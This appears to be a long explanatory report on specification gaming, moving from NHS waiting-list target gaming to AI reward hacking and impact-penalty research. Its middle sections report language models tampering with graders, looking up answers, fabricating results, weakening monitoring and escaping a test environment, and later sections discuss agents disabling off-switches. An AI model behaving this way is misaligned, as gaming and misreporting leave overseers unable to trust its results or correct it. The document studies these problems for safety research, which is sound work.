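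Relabelling can also raise the recorded incomes of the poorest. Suppose the two poorest people already receive free medicine that costs the state 15 each. If the statistical office starts counting the medicine as income, the recorded incomes become 25, 35, 30, 40 and 100, and the index falls to 0.28, although nobody has received anything new. The change might be a good one, since free medicine does make people better off, but it is a mistake to compare the new figure with last year's, which used the old definition.

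### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

People respond to targets in similar ways, and the English National Health Service (NHS) is one of the best-documented cases. From 2001, the government published an annual star rating for each NHS organisation, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers who did badly risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet production targets.

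The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments (A&E) fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004. By March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for planned admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, where governments had not adopted star ratings.

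Some of the improvement existed only in the records. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some times to bring them under the limit. In A&E, the official share of patients seen within four hours reached 96% in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been seen in that time. Patients may misremember how long they waited, though that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

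Some hospitals with a four-hour target for seeing A&E patients left them in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting it. Another target required emergency patients to have a bed within 12 hours, and one response was to put trolleys in hallways and call them beds. The National Audit Office found that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of these adjustments were not deliberate, because some junior staff were following established but incorrect procedures.

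Bevan and Hood use "gaming" broadly, to include neglecting whatever the targets leave out. In their most disturbing example, a major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. This report classes this as a side effect, because new patients did get their appointments on time.

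Other responses are harder to classify. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the week when the government measured A&E waits. Patients who came in that week presumably waited less, but the figure was a poor guide to waits during the rest of the year.

Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the data, much of which came from the organisations being assessed. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) estimated the targets' effect by comparing England with Scotland. The targets shortened waits for planned treatment by 13 days on average, and by considerably more for the longest waits. Hospitals also treated more of these patients, with no apparent reduction in emergency care or in the quality of treatment.

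Propper and colleagues also found some manipulation. Hospitals kept a separate "deferred list" for patients who were not ready for surgery, and time on that list did not count towards the target. Staff could therefore suspend a patient who was about to exceed the limit, or remove the patient from the lists altogether. Both happened more under the targets, but without harm to health on the measures they examined. A companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), found that the share of patients with long waits fell relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the improvement differed between the two.

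The four-hour target also seems to have helped patients. According to Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, it cut time in A&E by 21 minutes for the patients it affected and led doctors to admit more of them. Deaths also fell, although the target did not mention them. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, put these patients' chance of dying within a year at 8.7% instead of 9%, which meant about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. An auditor might still well have suspected gaming from the extra admissions, because admitting a patient stops the four-hour clock.

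### The argument over the waiting list in 2026

There is a similar dispute over the current English waiting list. The list counts pathways, which run from a patient's referral to the start of treatment or a decision not to treat. In 2025–26, 21.8 million pathways left the list, according to the parliamentary answer *NHS: Waiting Lists* (Smyth, 2026). Hospitals recorded 18.6 million as completed. The other 3.18 million were "unreported removals", for which the published data include no reason.

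Some unreported removals come from validation, in which staff check the list for duplicates, errors and people who no longer need treatment. Others are probably patients whose treatment nobody recorded at the time. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, says in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* that public data cannot show how many removals are of each kind.

Unreported removals made up about 15% of the total in 2025–26, which is not unusual. NHS England (2026) gives averages of 17% before the pandemic and 14% since 2021. Their timing looks worse. The NHS met the government's target for 65% of patients on the list to have waited no more than 18 weeks by March 2026, but experts quoted by the trade journal HSJ, in *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'*, attributed most of March's improvement to a record number of unreported removals.

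The health department denied massaging the figures. It said the NHS was completing over 55,000 more pathways a month than before, while validation was removing only 13,500 more (Healthcare Management, *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists*). Both sides could be right, since the department was describing a whole year and the experts a single month.

Removing duplicates makes a waiting list more accurate, so validation isn't gaming in itself, but it does shorten the list without treating anybody. According to an annex to an MP's letter to the Office for Statistics Regulation (2026), the department paid £32.5 million for validation in 2025–26 and holds no central count of the pathways removed. Without that count, it is hard to know how much of the reduction came from treatment.

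### Boats, blocks and a robotic hand

Software can find such loopholes without intention to deceive. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 examples in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind. One was the racing boat that circled in a harbour, and they traced its behaviour to a technique called reward shaping.

A reward that comes only at the end of a race is hard to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. In this game, the boat earned them by hitting green blocks on the track. Hitting the same blocks repeatedly earned more than finishing the race.

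"Potential-based" shaping does not have this effect. The designer gives every position a value, and the agent earns the change in value when it moves. Moving from a position worth 3 to one worth 5 earns 2, and moving back loses 2. A full circle earns nothing because it ends where it began. The green blocks added reward each time, with no matching deduction.

In another example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. The designers could have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one, but it's easy to forget such conditions until a machine violates them.

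Using human judges instead of a formula doesn't remove the problem, because judges can be fooled. A simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the person scoring it thought it had succeeded. A doctored survey would fool a government in the same way.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers usually assume an agent can't affect the specification of its own task. This assumption fails for a tax system that controls the statistical office's budget. They also expect mistakes in a specification to matter more as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

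### Language models that cheat on tests

The boat-racing program had no general knowledge of boats or races, so it could not have known what its designers intended. Current language models can usually explain what a user wants. But *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that models got high scores on programming and research tasks by tampering with the scoring or looking up the answers.

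OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks, but in every run on one task from another collection. METR suspected that the difference was partly because the model could see the whole scoring program in the second collection. METR also thought it might have missed some cases of cheating.

By June 2026, models were cheating often enough to undermine the measurement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained three very different estimates depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

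| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measure of what the model could do. Other evidence suggested that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models, so the 270-hour figure probably reflects its cheating more than its ability. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

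*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews many other cases. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of AI. The software company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark, and the model classified 63% of the successful solutions as found rather than worked out. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside organisations, apparently to cheat on their tests.

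The behaviour also occurs in ordinary use. The research group Transluce checked real programming sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring. In one dataset, it rated the misconduct as severe in nearly 2% of sessions.

### Would a modern system know what "reduce inequality" means?

A current language model can probably recognise that a government asking for less inequality doesn't want anyone to burn money or doctor a survey. Whether the model acts accordingly depends on its training, so the inequality example may still apply to current models, although many people's first reaction is that it describes an obsolete kind of machine.

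English hospital managers knew that the four-hour target was meant to get patients treated sooner, but some still kept patients waiting in ambulances. METR's tests suggest that language models can behave similarly. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans to cheat adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. But on some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted. METR also raises the possibility that models treat some tests as games in which unconventional solutions are fair.

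METR then tried stating the intention more clearly. With the original instructions for one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. Rogero reproduces the results for four additions to the instructions:

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

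None of the wordings came close to solving the problem. METR ran each version only 20 times, so the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs, which is too small to show whether any wording helped slightly.

METR attributes the cheating to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score, including successful cheating. A model may know that its user would object, but knowing this doesn't affect the score. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested this more directly by training o3 on claims about what users wanted and what the grading program would reward. Rogero reports that when the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more as training went on.

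OpenAI wanted to offer a "nerdy" personality as an option in ChatGPT and built a scoring model to reward it. The scoring model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models trained with it mentioned them more and more. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train later models, which made the mentions even more frequent. Probably none of these models had learned that "nerdy" means "interested in goblins".

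On most of METR's tasks, o3 cheated rarely or not at all. METR also thinks its tests are more like the automatically scored tasks used in training than like the training that teaches models to follow users' instructions. It says that more instruction training, in more varied settings, might be enough to stop this sort of cheating. More capable models do not always cheat more, either. Some of the studies Rogero reviews found more cheating among more capable models, with exceptions, and one found less.

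Clearer instructions can also reduce cheating. METR believes that a task's exact wording affects how often models cheat, and in some experiments with other tasks, changing how the model was used reduced the rate, though not to zero. Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat in training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling a model during training that cheating was allowed made these other behaviours less likely, apparently because the model was no longer being rewarded for disobedience. This technique, called inoculation prompting, has known gaps, and it limits the wider effects of cheating more than the cheating itself.

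METR's human testers are another reason to think that an incentive to game a measure doesn't always lead to gaming, in people or presumably in machines. They earned more for higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

If a minister asks a language model how to reduce inequality, its understanding of that phrase shapes the answer, and it will probably suggest something like the transfer. But if the government trains the same model over millions of trials, with a lower Gini index as the only reward, doctoring the survey earns as much reward as reducing inequality, provided the index falls by the same amount. The model might still explain very well what the government meant, because the training doesn't require its tax policy to match its explanation.

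## Penalising changes to the rest of the world

A designer who can't list everything a system might damage could instead penalise it for changing anything beyond its task. Researchers call this an impact penalty, or an impact regulariser. It discourages a robot from breaking a vase even if its designer never thought about vases, because a broken vase is a change. In the tax system, the same penalty might protect hospitals, courts and anything else the government didn't mention.

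Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the penalty a general form. At each step, the system receives

reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world the designer uses for comparison. The deviation, d, is how far the current state is from the baseline, and the weight β is the penalty for each unit of deviation.

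One reason to penalise irreversible changes rather than ban them is that some tasks require them. A robot banned from making them couldn't make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. With a penalty, it can break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, and still walk round a vase in its path, because knocking the vase over would save only a little time.

### The five incomes with a penalty

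For the five people with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, the simplest deviation measure adds up the changes in their incomes relative to what they would have if the system did nothing.

| Measure | Gini index | Deviation, counting all income changes | Deviation, counting only losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer | 0.20 | 60 | 30 |
| Destruction | 0.23 | 60 | 60 |
| Flattening | 0 | 160 | 160 |
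| Exclusion | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for the transfer is 60 because the same 30 counts once as a loss and once as a gain. The penalty for destruction is also 60, all of it for losses. The penalty therefore gives the system no reason to prefer helping two people to burning the money. If the system does prefer the transfer, it is only because the index is slightly lower afterwards.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a similar problem in a chemical plant. The plant's controller receives a reward for production and a penalty for the mass of waste. If one reaction produces a little toxic waste and another produces more waste that is harmless, the penalty favours the toxic one. Increasing the penalty's weight, β, doesn't help, because a high enough β makes the plant stop operating.

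If the penalty counts only losses, it differs between the two measures, at 30 for the transfer and 60 for destruction. Some recent methods take a similar approach. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only the negative changes an action causes, averaged over several estimates of value. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β times a harm rate, which compares an action with a reference action. For example, surgery might leave some early-stage patients worse off than a less invasive treatment would.

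The penalty's weight, β, matters as much as the way the penalty measures change. Suppose the system earns one point for each 0.01 it cuts from the Gini index. Before the penalty, flattening earns 40 points, the transfer 20, destruction about 17 and exclusion about 7. The table shows which of these policies scores best at four values of β.

| β | Best measure, counting all changes | Best measure, counting only losses |
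|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Flattening | Flattening |
| 0.21 | Transfer | Transfer |
| 0.30 | Exclusion | Transfer |
| 0.50 | Exclusion | Exclusion |

If the penalty counts all changes, the system chooses the transfer only when β is between 0.20 and about 0.215. If it counts only losses, the range widens to about 0.15 to 0.43. Above either range, the penalty on real changes is so heavy that the system doctors the survey instead, which changes nobody's income and so incurs no penalty. The designer could add the survey's coverage to the deviation measure, but only after realising that the system might change the survey.

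Even with a tamper-proof survey, the penalty weight β is hard to set. Lindner and colleagues explain that designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the system does something useful. If the steps are too large, the system can go straight from inaction to harm. In this example, with a penalty on all income changes, the system does nothing when β is 0.35 and puts everyone on 8 when β is 0.15. Lindner and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein with observing that the useful range can be very small and hard to find safely.

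The problem is probably worse in a real economy, where any tax change affects who hires whom and where people live. Lindner and colleagues argue that in an environment this sensitive, nearly everything the system does will look like a large change. A penalty strong enough to prevent harm may then prevent all action. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the system's actions, rather than two exact histories, so that chance events wouldn't count as the system's impact. They knew of no method that did this.

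### What to compare the world with

The most obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the system began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a simple game in which an agent moves between squares. In this game, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. But with most of the penalties they tried, the agent took the dish off the belt, because if the customer ate the sushi, the world would permanently differ from its starting state. They called this behaviour interference.

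A tax system could interfere in the same way. Suppose the person on 20 is training as a nurse and will earn 35 next year. With a starting-state baseline that counts all changes, the system incurs a penalty for this rise even though it did not cause it, and could avoid the penalty by closing the course. It could also avoid a penalty by blocking a pay deal won by a trade union.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the system had never acted. The nurse's pay would have risen anyway, so the system is no longer penalised for the rise. But this baseline can give the system a reason to undo its own good work, behaviour that Krakovna and colleagues called offsetting. In another of their games, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it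 stays intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt.

Suppose the government rewards the tax system once, when a census confirms that the index has fallen. After that, the transfer brings no further reward but still counts as a deviation. The system could remove the deviation by taking the money back from the two poorest people and returning it to the richest.

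Rewarding the system every year would make this less attractive, but wouldn't stop the system from undoing the transfer's other benefits. If the two poorest people can now afford medicine and live longer, their survival is also a change from the inaction baseline, and a penalty that counts changes in health would give the system a reason to close their clinic. Lindner and colleagues point out that people often want a task done because of such consequences, but designers can rarely assign a reward to every one.

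The stepwise inaction baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the system had skipped only its latest action, so each action is penalised only once. After the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. To catch delayed damage, the designer can simulate what happens with and without the action, with the agent doing nothing further in either case. In these tests, the stepwise baseline avoided both interference and offsetting.

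A stepwise penalty can also remove an agent's incentive to prevent delayed harm from its earlier actions. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to open its front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty penalises the agent for the future breakage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the default outcome is a broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. The inaction baseline assumes the agent never opened the door and the vase stayed intact, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

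In the tax case, the system might suspend hospital inspections for a month to pay for the first round of transfers. With a stepwise baseline, it would have no reason to restart them. If the penalty counted changes in both directions, restarting them would add to it. Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that existing baselines either allowed both good and bad offsetting or prevented both, and that researchers needed a new one.

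Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. A car on a winding road will crash if the system driving it does nothing, so the stepwise penalty compares coffee spilled on the seats with a crashed car and adds nothing for the spill. For a system that runs the treasury, it isn't obvious what doing nothing means. The baseline is sensible if last year's tax rates stay in force. But if doing nothing means that nobody collects taxes or pays nurses, hospitals close in the baseline, and the system incurs no penalty for closing one itself.

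### Reachable states

The deviation measure could be based on how hard it would be to return to the baseline. A serious drawback is that one irreversible action already incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent would be penalised no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how much harder it has become to reach other states of the world. If the agent can predict exactly what its actions will do, the reachability of state y from state x is

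R(x; y) = γᴺ

where N is the number of steps on the shortest route from x to y, and γ is at most 1. If y can't be reached from x at all, R is 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

where |S| is the number of states and the sum covers every state s. Because of the "max", a gain in reaching one state doesn't cancel a loss in reaching another.

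Suppose γ is 1, so that R is 1 for a state the agent can reach and 0 for one it can't. A room contains two vases, each intact or broken, and two places where the agent can stand, which makes eight possible states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all eight. After it breaks one, it can reach only the four in which that vase is broken, so d is 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach two, and d is 0.75. The penalty grows with the damage, as intended, though each extra broken vase adds less than the one before.

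Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a game in which a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can take the shortest route to the goal by pushing the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable. An agent with no penalty took the short route, and so did one whose penalty depended only on whether it could return to the baseline. An agent penalised using relative reachability took the longer route.

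The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. It also treats all states as equally important, so losing access to a slightly different arrangement of furniture counts as much as losing access to a state in which everyone is healthy.

### Attainable goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. The agent doesn't have to pursue them, but it pays for any change in how much it could earn if it did. For an action a in state s, it receives

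R(s, a) − β × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the ordinary reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the most the agent could still earn on auxiliary goal i after the action. (Turner and colleagues write the weight as λ.) Dividing by the total in the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and reaching the window. If the agent does nothing, it could still earn 10 on each. Walking through the vase reduces the flower figure to 0 and raises the window figure to 11, because the agent is now nearer the window. The changes add up to 11, and dividing by 20, the total for doing nothing, gives 0.55. A step round the vase might change each figure by only 0.5, which gives 0.05.

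The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer really wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random in their experiments, and in one game five were enough to prevent the side effect. Their explanation is that being able to achieve one goal often goes with being able to achieve others. A broken machine, for instance, interferes with nearly every plan for a factory.

They tested the method in five gridworlds, with these results:

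| What the agent should avoid | Attainable utility | Attainable utility, counting only decreases | Relative reachability with an inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its own off-switch | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | Passed | Passed | Failed |
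| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve more of almost any goal if it disables the switch. A penalty only on decreases in what the agent can achieve would not discourage this, which is why the penalty covers increases too. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the same penalty and counts absolute changes for a related reason, to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. Krakovna and colleagues had noted that such a penalty can also get in the way of desirable change.

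The designer of a tax system could use one penalty rule for changes to people's incomes and another for changes to the system's own powers. For incomes, penalising only losses works better, because the transfer is meant to raise the poorest person's income. The rule for the system's powers should penalise increases too, or the system could make itself harder to switch off without any penalty.

### Tests in larger worlds

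The gridworlds in the 2019 tests had only dozens of states and usually one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced harder games based on John Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid, creating or removing cells for a reward. It can easily destroy other patterns on the way, and the games score this damage separately from the reward. The first agents trained on these games earned high rewards but caused large side effects.

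Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. They used only one auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from what the agent saw while exploring at random. The table compares their agent with one trained by the same method without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty |
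|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easier version | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells, more patterns to damage | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |

The agent sometimes earned more with the penalty than without it, and Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty had accidentally helped the agent learn the task. The results also varied with the generated levels. In separate tests on the easier creation task, with the same default settings, the agent kept 98% of the reward and caused just over half the side effects.

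The experiments also tested a simpler penalty on every difference from the starting state. On two of the three tasks without random cells, it prevented more damage than attainable utility preservation did, but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent moved erratically and usually earned no reward. An economy is more like the task with random cells, since people change jobs, have children and move house whatever the government does.

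The penalty weight caused problems here too. As Turner and colleagues raised it, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving. In the 2019 gridworlds, an agent with a weight above 1 never reached its goal. Reaching it would have ended the game, and with it the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, and the penalty for that was larger than the reward.

SafeLife is far more complex than a room with a vase, but its patterns have no interests, and nobody disagrees about whether they should survive. Experiments in it can show that a penalty reduces disruption, but not whether the penalty would allow a change that some people want and others oppose.

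### Rewarding the ability to do something else later

The 2020 paper with the front-door example starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want to use the same environment for something else later. Its method gives the agent an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. The simplest version sums γᴺ over all the states somebody might later want to reach, where N is again the number of steps to each one. An agent that breaks the vase loses the reward from tasks such as arranging flowers in it.

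This version also encourages interference. When a person eats a meal, every future task that involves the food becomes impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added a second, imaginary agent that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing. The real agent gets credit for a future task only if the imaginary one could also complete it, and the credit depends on whichever agent would take longer. Under the default policy the person eats the food, so the real agent gets no credit for saving it.

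They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere when actions have predictable results, which is not the case in an economy. They left open how to choose the default policy, which is the difficulty in the treasury example.

### A penalty that favours the existing distribution

Lindner and colleagues state openly that impact penalties rest on the assumption that the world already roughly suits people. A government that asks for less inequality doesn't share that assumption, so a penalty that treats all changes alike will discourage the reduction in inequality it wants as well as the harm it fears.

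If the transfer had already taken place, the incomes would be 25, 35, 30, 40 and 70. Reversing it would mean taking 15 from each of the two people who gained and giving 30 to the richest. The penalty for this would be 60 if it counted all changes and 30 if it counted only losses, the same as for the original transfer. The penalty therefore favours whichever distribution came first, so its designer has taken a side on redistribution, perhaps without meaning to.

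Leaving incomes out of the deviation measure would avoid this, but would also remove the protection against destroying income. Penalties based on reachable states or attainable goals may do better. A government can usually reverse a transfer by taxing the money back, whereas destroying 60 of income leaves less money for any purpose. Such a penalty could therefore penalise the transfer less than the destruction, even though both change incomes by the same total amount.

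Such a measure penalises changes most when they are hard to reverse, so it would favour temporary reductions in inequality over lasting ones. Sending a poor family's children to university can reduce inequality for decades, and nobody can take the education back. A yearly cash payment may incur a much smaller penalty because it can stop at any time.

According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), the attainable-utility and future-task methods protect the agent's own options rather than other people's. A kitchen robot that protects its own options largely protects its owner's too, since anything it breaks is lost to both. But a tax system might close a village library or exile someone who pays no tax without losing much of its own ability to do other things.

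### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used their model of a world with many attributes to show what the remedy would achieve if it worked perfectly. In their Proposition 2, the system can change the attributes in its objective but must leave every other attribute at its starting level. The designer sets the proxy equal to the value that people would place on the world with the omitted attributes at those levels. Because the omitted attributes never change, the proxy equals the true value in every state the system can reach, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true value.

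In the country with four attributes, the system could then raise equality from 2 to 5 but would have to stop there, because any further increase would reduce output, health or freedom. Total value would end at 20, the best possible, instead of 10.

The restriction doesn't always lead to the best state. If output also started at 2, it would have to stay there. Equality could rise to about 6.8, and total value would increase from 14 to 18.8, still short of 20. But nothing would get worse, which optimising the proxy without the restriction can't guarantee.

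Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is very hard. In the inequality case, someone also has to decide what belongs in the set. If the set includes total income, the system can make the transfer, which leaves the total at 200, but can't burn the money or flatten incomes. If the set includes each person's income, the system can't redistribute anything.

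Even the rule about total income is too strict when taxes affect how much people work. Every tax in the two-worker economy lowers total income, including the one that gives the poorer person the most, so a system that had to keep the total constant could never tax anyone. To help the poorer person, a government would have to accept some loss of total income and decide how much.

### A hedge against learning the objective later

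A penalty can make sense even for someone who thinks the existing distribution is unjust. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, treated it as a safeguard against specifying the wrong objective. In their model, the system starts with a probability for each objective that might be the true one. At a random later time, a person reveals the true objective, and the system pursues it from then on.

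Their Theorem 2.7 splits the value of any plan into the reward the system can expect before the correction, averaged over the possible objectives, and its average ability to pursue the true objective afterwards. The best plan balances the two. If the correction will never come, only the first matters. If it could come soon, the system should be careful not to ruin anything the true objective might need.

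When the chance of a correction is the same at each step, say p, the best plan maximises the average reward minus a penalty whose weight, β, is p/(1 − p). With a 10% chance at each step, β is 0.11, and with a 50% chance it is 1. The penalty is the system's ability to pursue the possible objectives from a baseline state minus its ability to pursue them from its current state. Unlike the absolute-change penalty, it rewards an increase in that ability.

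Suppose the ministers realise in three years that they really wanted better lives for the poorest. They can easily change the amounts if the system has made transfers, but they can't recover much of what was lost if it has burned the money or closed the medical schools. On this view, the penalty preserves the government's ability to choose another distribution later, which is a better reason for caution than a belief that the present distribution is right.

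Waiting can also do harm, because a child who grows up in a household with an income of 10 may be harmed in ways that no later policy can repair. Theorem 2.7 accounts for this harm if the system's possible objectives include the child's welfare, because the harm would then lower both the reward before the correction and the reward achievable afterwards. If the possible objectives include only different inequality indices, the calculation omits the harm to the child.

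Turner and colleagues tested the idea in two of the earlier gridworlds by drawing 1,000 random objectives and revealing each one after ten steps. The agent with the attainable-utility penalty scored higher than an ordinary agent on 78% of the objectives in the game with the crate, but on only 49% in the game with the person, although its average score there was slightly better. They didn't know why the two games differed.

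They also warned that an agent that values its own future abilities may prevent people from correcting it. They had not derived any existing penalty as an exact solution to the problem, and they said that choosing the baseline and deciding whether to count increases was still "more of an art than a science".

### Asking the people affected

A neutral penalty can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so the designer could get that information from people. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the states in relative reachability could have different weights, which a system might learn from human feedback. Lindner and colleagues suggested that a system could ask the designer for guidance when the penalty is high, particularly when the penalty conflicts with the task reward.

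*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that learns the penalty from feedback instead of using a fixed β. The method prioritises the assigned task but allows a certain loss of performance, called the slack, and looks for the option with the fewest side effects within that limit.

Suppose the five people's feedback leads to a penalty that counts only losses of income. The lowest possible Gini index is 0, so a slack of 0.25 would allow any policy that brings the index to 0.25 or below. Flattening, destruction and the transfer all qualify, and the system would choose the transfer because it has the smallest losses. With a slack of 0.15, only flattening qualifies. With a slack of 0.35, exclusion also qualifies, and the system would choose it because nobody loses income. The slack is easier to explain to a minister than β, but the designer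 still has to set it within a limited range for the system to choose the transfer.

Feedback would also bring the disagreement about redistribution into the penalty. The richest person would probably report the loss of 30 as a serious harm, while the two poorest might consider the lack of a transfer worse. If every unit of lost income counts the same, the penalty still favours the existing distribution, but if losses count for more when they fall on poorer people, moving 30 from the richest person to the two poorest incurs a smaller penalty than moving it back. The designer would then have to justify the weights, as an economist must justify a welfare function.

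## Better objectives, weaker optimisation and human correction

A designer who has to justify the weights in an impact penalty could put them into the objective instead. The objective itself would then rank transferring the money above burning it.

### Scores that count income as well as its spread

The economist Amartya Sen proposed judging a distribution by its mean income multiplied by 1 − G, where G is the Gini index. For incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, the mean is 40 and the index is 0.40, so the score is 24. Multiplied out for five people, this is a weighted sum of their incomes, with weights of 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04 from the poorest to the richest. The top income counts for little, but it does count, so burning it lowers the score. (Equality times productivity, the objective in *The AI Economist*, gives the top income no weight.)

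Anthony Atkinson, another economist, asked what income would be just as good as the present distribution if everybody had it. The answer, the equally distributed equivalent income, depends on how strongly a society dislikes inequality, a number written ε:

(Σxᵢ^(1 − ε) / n)^(1 / (1 − ε))

This is the ordinary mean when ε is 0, the geometric mean as ε approaches 1, and the harmonic mean when ε is 2. For very large values of ε, it approaches the lowest income. The geometric mean of the five incomes is 29.9, so a society with an inequality aversion (ε) of 1 would accept a quarter less total income in return for equal shares.

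| Measure | Sen | Atkinson, ε = 1 | Atkinson, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 29.9 | 22.9 |
| Transfer | 32 | 37.4 | 35.4 |
| Destruction | 21.6 | 24.9 | 21.4 |
| Flattening | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Exclusion of the poorest | 31.9 | 39.4 | 33.8 |

All three scores rank the transfer above doing nothing, and rank destruction and flattening below doing nothing. A system that maximised any of them would have no reason to level down.

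The last row is much less reassuring. Sen's score is almost as high for the doctored survey as for the transfer, and the geometric mean ranks the doctored survey first. With an aversion of 2, the transfer scores higher, but the doctored survey still scores far better than doing nothing. Each score is a kind of average over the people surveyed, so it rises when the survey leaves out somebody with a low income.

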